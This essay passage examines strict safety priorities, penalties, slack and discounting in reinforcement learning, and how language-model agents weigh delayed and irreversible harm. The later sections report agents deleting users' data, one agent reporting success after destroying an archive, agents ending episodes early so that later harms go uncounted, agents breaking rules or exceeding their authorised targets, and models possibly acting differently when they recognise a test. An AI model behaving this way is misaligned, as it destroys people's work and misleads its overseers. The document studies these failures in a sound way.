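One drawback of simply choosing an enormous penalty is that it can slow learning, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues found in a small grid world with lava. Their method instead has the agent estimate the penalty from the highest and lowest values it has learned so far. In practice, the method treats C as 1, which is correct only when actions have predictable results. Otherwise, the agent raises its penalty each time it accidentally enters an unsafe state. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but it can't help prevent a disaster that can happen only once.

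No finite penalty reproduces the full lexicographic ranking, however. Suppose policies A and B carry no risk of disaster, with A earning nothing and B earning 100, while C earns 100 with a 0.1% chance of disaster. A policy that follows C with a one-in-a-million chance and B otherwise has a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster, so strict priority ranks it below A. But with a penalty of 100,000 for disaster, it scores almost 100, far above A. Raising the penalty doesn't solve this, because we can always make the chance of following C smaller.

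Skalse and Abate prove more generally that no single Markov reward gives the same ranking of policies as two rewards in strict order, unless one of the two ranks all policies equally or they give the same or exactly opposite rankings. Matching only the optimal policy is easier, because most comparisons between policies don't affect it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that, for an agent choosing a single action, the forbidden actions only have to score below the best permitted action, not all of them.

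It is also debatable whether we want the ranking that a penalty fails to reproduce. Few people would give up a reward of 100 to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster unless the disaster were enormous.

### When no two plans are equally safe

If avoiding harm comes strictly first, any difference in risk, however small, overrides any reward. Almost every action slightly changes the chance of a disaster, so two plans hardly ever carry equal risk and the agent hardly ever considers reward. An agent that puts avoiding human deaths strictly first would never deliver a parcel, because driving to the door is slightly more likely to kill someone than staying parked.

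Errors in the agent's estimates make this worse. Suppose two routes both have a true risk of 1%, and the agent estimates each risk from 10,000 simulated trips. It counts the same number of disasters on both routes only about 3% of the time. Otherwise it picks the route with fewer simulated disasters, so almost half the time it takes the less rewarding route without being any safer.

Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only goals that can't be traded off, and that these may be less common in practice. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, call a strict order too rigid because it forbids even a minimal risk for a large saving. They add *slack*, an amount δ by which the agent may fall short of the best achievable safety to gain reward.

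A different reply is to set a threshold, as Gábor and colleagues did in 1998. The agent then treats every plan that meets the threshold as equally safe. To see how these rules differ, suppose an agent must choose one of three routes and cannot randomize. The slow route gives a reward of 10, the middle one 50 and the fast one 100. The columns give the risks of the slow, middle and fast routes in two places, one more dangerous than the other.

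| Rule | Risks of 0.1%, 0.2% and 3% | Risks of 1.1%, 1.2% and 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Slow | Slow |
| Penalty of 100,000 | Slow | Slow |
| Penalty of 10,000 | Middle | Middle |
| Slack of 0.5 percentage points | Middle | Middle |
| Threshold of 1%, or the safest route if none meets it | Middle | Slow |

Slack seems the most natural repair, since it lets the agent ignore differences too small to matter or measure. But it makes the agent's preferences depend on which options are available. Suppose three routes have risks of 0%, 1% and 2%, with higher pay for higher risk, and the agent takes the best-paid route whose risk is within 1 percentage point of the lowest available. It takes the 1% route. If the 0% route closes, the agent switches to the 2% route, although neither remaining route has changed.

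The slack δ also has to cover the agent's losses over the whole task. Wray and colleagues therefore let the agent lose at most (1 − γ)δ at each step, which keeps the discounted sum of losses to at most δ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the agent may lose up to 0.0001 per step. But an action that leads to a certain disaster 917 or more steps later also loses less than 0.0001 in discounted safety, so it is permitted. The designer could prevent this by not discounting safety, but then γ = 1 and the permitted loss per step is 0. If the task has a known number of steps N, the designer could permit a loss of δ/N at each step instead.

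Wray and colleagues also let the order of priorities depend on the state. In their example, roads where the car can drive itself come strictly first when the driver is tired, and travel time comes first, with some slack, when the driver is alert. They show that when the order varies this way, a fixed weighted sum of the rewards may fail to produce the optimal policy, so a large penalty cannot always replace a strict priority. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein applied priorities with slack to side effects that the designer's model leaves out. They report that their method, which learns a penalty from feedback, reduced side effects in three test domains.

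Thresholds are harder to plan with. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) notes that the Bellman equation doesn't apply to them, so earlier methods were heuristics without guarantees, and some never reached the goal. For example, suppose the threshold is a 98% chance of safety, and the agent is equally likely to enter a state with a 100% chance or one with a 97% chance. Its overall chance is 98.5%, which meets the threshold. But if the agent counts everything above 98% as 98%, the average over the next states is 97.5%, which is below the threshold. The paper proposes fixes, along with a method that improves the most important objective still below its threshold.

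A third reply is to reserve strict priority for very few outcomes. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment that it isn't supposed to leave. This may work well if most actions have no effect on whether the system gets out, because many plans are then exactly equal in safety and the agent can choose between them by reward. It works less well for human extinction, since almost anything an agent does could change its probability by a tiny amount. A designer can set these amounts to zero in the agent's model, but that is a form of slack.

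### Training agents to put safety first

A learning agent never knows exact values, so it needs some tolerance, ε, even if its designer wants a strict order. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes algorithms that keep only the policies that score within ε of the best on the first goal, then maximise the second goal among those. Unlike a fixed limit on harm, this approach doesn't require the designer to know in advance how much safety is achievable. If the lowest possible risk is 3%, a 1% limit leaves the agent with no permitted policy, while a lexicographic agent aims for 3%.

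These early algorithms were proven to converge under certain assumptions, but had no guarantee of safety during learning. *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues, 2025) presents the first algorithm for several ordered goals with a proven bound on *regret*, how much the agent loses while learning. The result covers environments whose rewards and transitions have a simple linear form.

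*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on agents that learn only from recorded data, so that training can't cause accidents. The agent alternates between reducing its safety cost and increasing its reward. While it increases reward, it also incurs a penalty for safety cost, and the weight of this penalty rises whenever the cost exceeds a budget.

On 12 simulated robot tasks, LexiSafe kept its average safety cost within the budget every time, and its average reward was 0.69 on a scale adjusted for each task. FISOR, a rival method that uses hard constraints, averaged only 0.42. But FISOR had a lower safety cost on all 12 tasks, averaging 6% of the budget compared with 56% for LexiSafe, so it would be the better method if safety came strictly first. The results therefore support learning in stages with a budget, but provide little evidence about strict priority.

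Yang and colleagues also compared their method with a penalty-based algorithm in a driving simulator. In one setup, their agent had to avoid crashes first, then avoid speeding, and then maximise reward. In the other, avoiding speeding came before avoiding crashes. In both, the agent met the limit on the higher-priority harm before turning to the other. The standard algorithm, which subtracted a weighted sum of the two harms from the reward, did not reliably meet the limits at any crash weight they tried, from 10 to 5,000.

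This is reasonable evidence that priorities can be easier to train than penalties, although it comes from one driving environment. Penalties may still be able to express the task, since an algorithm can fail to learn from a reward even when the optimal policy for that reward is good.

Late and irreversible harms would be a much harder test. Yang and colleagues discount costs by 0.995 per step, so a harm 1,000 steps away keeps only 0.7% of its weight even though safety nominally comes first. Their upper bound on the data needed grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the bound by 10,000. They say the bound may be loose for large neural networks, but they also assume that the recorded data cover everything the agent might do, and there are no recordings of a disaster that has never happened.

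## How do present AI agents weigh later consequences?

Designers may choose a low discount factor γ because it can make learning easier, regardless of how much they value the future. We therefore can't infer from a γ of 0.99 in a training program that anyone wants the agent to give late harms so little weight.

### Discounting to make learning easier

An agent that learns by trial and error must work out which of its actions led to good results. It can add up the rewards that followed each action, but most of those rewards also depend on chance and on its other actions. If 1,000 steps follow an action, and chance adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward at each step, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 32. Weighting the reward t steps after the action by 0.99ᵗ reduces this to about 7.

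Discounting makes early effects easier to detect and late ones harder. If an action lowers the next reward by 10, the effect is about a third of the noise without discounting and 1.4 times the noise with it. If the action instead lowers the reward 500 steps later by 10, discounting shrinks the effect from a third of the noise to less than 1% of it. A designer who cares equally about both harms may still get an agent that learns to avoid only the early one.

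If the discount factor γ is part of the goal, the discounted sum is also the right measure of the finished agent. If γ is only a training setting, the designer judges the agent another way, such as by the share of tasks it completes, and can pick whichever γ gives the best result. Once a language model is trained, γ affects its behavior only through the actions that training reinforced, so we have to look at how training assigns credit and at what the model then does to learn how it weighs later consequences.

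### Where the episode ends

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it use tools, for example to edit files or send messages. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu et al., 2026) describes the usual way to train such agents. The model attempts the same task several times, and an automatic check at the end gives each attempt a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. GRPO, a common algorithm, then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, every turn in those two gets a credit of about 1.6, and every turn in the other six gets about −0.5.

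Training gives the first turn of an episode as much credit as the last, so the discount factor γ is effectively 1 within the episode. But a harm that appears after the episode has a weight of zero. If a successful attempt deleted the user's only backup, training reinforces the deletion as strongly as the useful work, unless the check for success covers the backup.

The table compares this cut-off with exponential discounting. It shows how large a one-off harm must be to deter an agent from a shortcut that gives an immediate reward of 1, if the episode ends 50 turns after the shortcut.

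| Delay of the harm | γ = 0.95, no cut-off | γ = 0.99, no cut-off | γ = 1, cut-off after 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | Above 1.7 | Above 1.1 | Above 1 |
| 40 turns | Above 7.8 | Above 1.5 | Above 1 |
| 60 turns | Above 22 | Above 1.8 | Never deters |
| 1,000 turns | Above 2 × 10²² | Above 23,200 | Never deters |

The cut-off handles harms within the episode better than discounting does, but it ignores all later harms, however large. An agent with a fixed lifetime would also ignore harms after its end, but present AI agents can often choose when their episode ends. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, an attempt ends when the model declares the task complete or reaches a limit of 50 turns. An agent whose shortcut will cause a leak in ten turns could finish in nine, so that the leak would not reduce its reward.

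The grader can correct this by penalising predicted future damage, but the penalty's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the forecast. At the end of an episode, it is easy to check for a missing backup but harder to check for a slow leak.

A pass-or-fail reward limits this correction further, because the largest possible penalty is failing the attempt. An agent that wipes a whole disk gets the same 0 as one that deletes a single file, and an agent that is going to fail anyway loses no reward by causing more harm.

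### A tax on extra turns

Discounting a reward that comes only at the end does not change how policies rank if every episode has the same length. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that a policy's expected score is then γᴺ times its probability of success, where γ is the discount factor and N is the episode length. The factor γᴺ is the same for every policy.

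If an episode can end early, depending on what the agent does, a success at time T scores γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor, so the agent gains by finishing sooner. Suppose a task involves deleting old files. An agent that deletes them at once succeeds 90% of the time, and one that first spends five turns checking for backups succeeds 93% of the time. At γ = 0.99, the extra turns reduce the careful agent's relative score to 0.93 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.884, so the agent that skips the check scores higher, at 0.90.

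Adalat and colleagues show that a γ of about 0.9998 is enough to limit this bias to one percentage point, measured as the gap between the discounted score and the true probability of success, in episodes of up to 50 turns. They point out that a designer can also set γ to 1, because the total reward stays finite when episodes end.

Ma and colleagues tested the effect of discounting on language-model agents by training Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, where an agent carries out tasks across several apps. Their method reruns the task's checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any increase in the share of checks passed. They compared a discount factor of γ = 1, which means no discounting, with γ = 0.95, using three training runs for each.

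With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, an extra turn lowers the credit for earlier turns by 5% of the discounted reward still to come, even if the extra turn was necessary. Ma and colleagues call this a *length tax*. In at least 92% of the groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, the share fell to at most 16%.

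The agents learned to take fewer turns. With discounting, attempts were 9% shorter than GRPO's for the smallest model and 20% shorter for the middle one. The share of tasks completed fell from 71.5% to 68.5% for the smallest model, from 78.2% to 68.2% for the middle one and from 78.7% to 65.1% for the largest. The middle model's results by difficulty were:

| Tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
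|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Ma and colleagues write that success on easy tasks hardly changed, which is true of the smallest model (93.3% to 92.6%) but not of this one. Results with discounting also varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 5.7 and 7.4 percentage points for the two larger models. Still, success fell at all three sizes, which is fairly good evidence that a γ meant only as a training setting can change what an agent learns to do.

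The experiments didn't measure harm, but the turns an agent learns to skip could include ones a careful agent would use to check something before deleting it. With γ = 1, this method neither penalizes nor rewards a turn spent checking.

### What models choose when asked

A model's choices might reveal a discount rate even if nobody gave it one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 paid 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, the model gives money at that delay a weight of 0.5. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, a hyperbola fitted the weights closely and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across the models they tested, the hyperbola fitted larger models' weights better.

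Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of a discount curve doesn't show this. A hyperbolic curve with k = 1 per month gives an outcome 60 months away only 1.6% of the weight of an immediate one, while an exponential curve that loses 1% a month gives it 55%. The main analysis also excluded models with inconsistent answers, so the finding applies only to models whose answers were consistent enough to fit a curve.

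Studies disagree about how steeply models discount. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard 27-item questionnaire and found that models discounted less steeply. Their discount rate, k, was below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people, so a payment 100 days away kept more than two-thirds of its weight for the models and about 43% for people. The two studies used different models and questions, so we can't tell whether models have become more patient. Step-by-step reasoning made a small model less patient and a somewhat larger one more patient.

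Some models may not have a discount curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra money offered for waiting. In most models, including several that reason before answering, the chance of choosing the later payment didn't change in the steady way that any sensible discount curve implies.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models notice that a payment will come too late. They offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years, and stated a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. One small Qwen model chose the late payment about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options were listed. Only leading commercial models, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a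 simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

It is also unclear whose preferences these answers reflect. *EconEvals* (2025) tells the model to choose for a user between $100 now and another sum up to five years later, so the answer may be a guess about what the user wants. It also tests whether the model can follow an interest rate given in the prompt, which is arguably more useful for a designer to know. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model said that it had no preference of its own and had answered by estimating a typical human discount rate. Models' explanations of their own answers are weak evidence, but this one is plausible because economists have used similar questions for decades.

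Mazeika and colleagues tested whether these stated preferences predict a model's answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time, which suggests that the estimates aren't just a product of the multiple-choice format. But the test still measured answers rather than actions, and a preference between two payments may be weak evidence of whether an agent will delete an archive to finish sooner.

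### What agents do when an action can't be undone

Coding agents provide more direct evidence because they can destroy people's work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that even a simple instruction to clean a folder can lead to permanent data loss. OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered the user's edits. It therefore trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for not reverting them. This puts the harm within the training episode, so it can affect the reward.

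*GPT-5.5* (2026), an independent digest of a later model's launch, reports that OpenAI's score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.86 to 0.90. The score for a harder task, in which the model must undo its own changes without destroying the user's work, rose from 0.18 to 0.52. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, the model still failed the harder task about half the time.

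An agent that values keeping its options open should be more willing to act when it can undo the action. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents on the same tasks with a reversible action and an irreversible one. In one condition, four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. In another, three did so by 29 to 38 points. Some agents therefore respond to irreversibility, but most did not show a difference this large. Some also raised doubts only after acting. When a Qwen model went ahead with an irreversible cancellation in one condition, its final message mentioned another possible match 63% of the time.

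*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash carried out an irreversible mass deletion without asking for confirmation. It also deleted an archive folder it had just created, then reported success. The case shows that a model can follow an instruction to delete without considering what the deletion will destroy, though one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

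Time pressure might make such mistakes more likely. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that deadlines and tight budgets lead agents to put finishing the task ahead of safety rules. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests agents under 11 levels of this kind of pressure, for example by reducing the time left before a deadline. Pressure can also make a task harder, so *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) uses matched controls to separate the effect of an incentive from that of difficulty.

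*Instrumental Choices* (2026) found that agents rarely broke rules to take a useful shortcut. Making the shortcut more useful, or necessary for success, increased rule-breaking more than raising the stakes described in the prompt did. An agent that maximised a discounted sum of utilities should respond to both changes, since each increases its gain from the shortcut.

A deadline changes the value of finishing quickly but not when the harm occurs. To measure how agents discount harm, a test would have to offer the same shortcut with the same harm at different delays, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 turns, and record how often agents take the shortcut. Repeating the test with a repairable version of the harm would show whether irreversibility affects their choices separately from delay.

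An agent trained on pass-or-fail rewards also loses no reward by causing damage during a task it can't complete. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports fewer potentially destructive actions, such as those that cause data loss, in browsing and office work. But it warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and that a model may recognise when it is being tested. If Astra was careful only because it recognised the test, it might be less careful with a real user's files.
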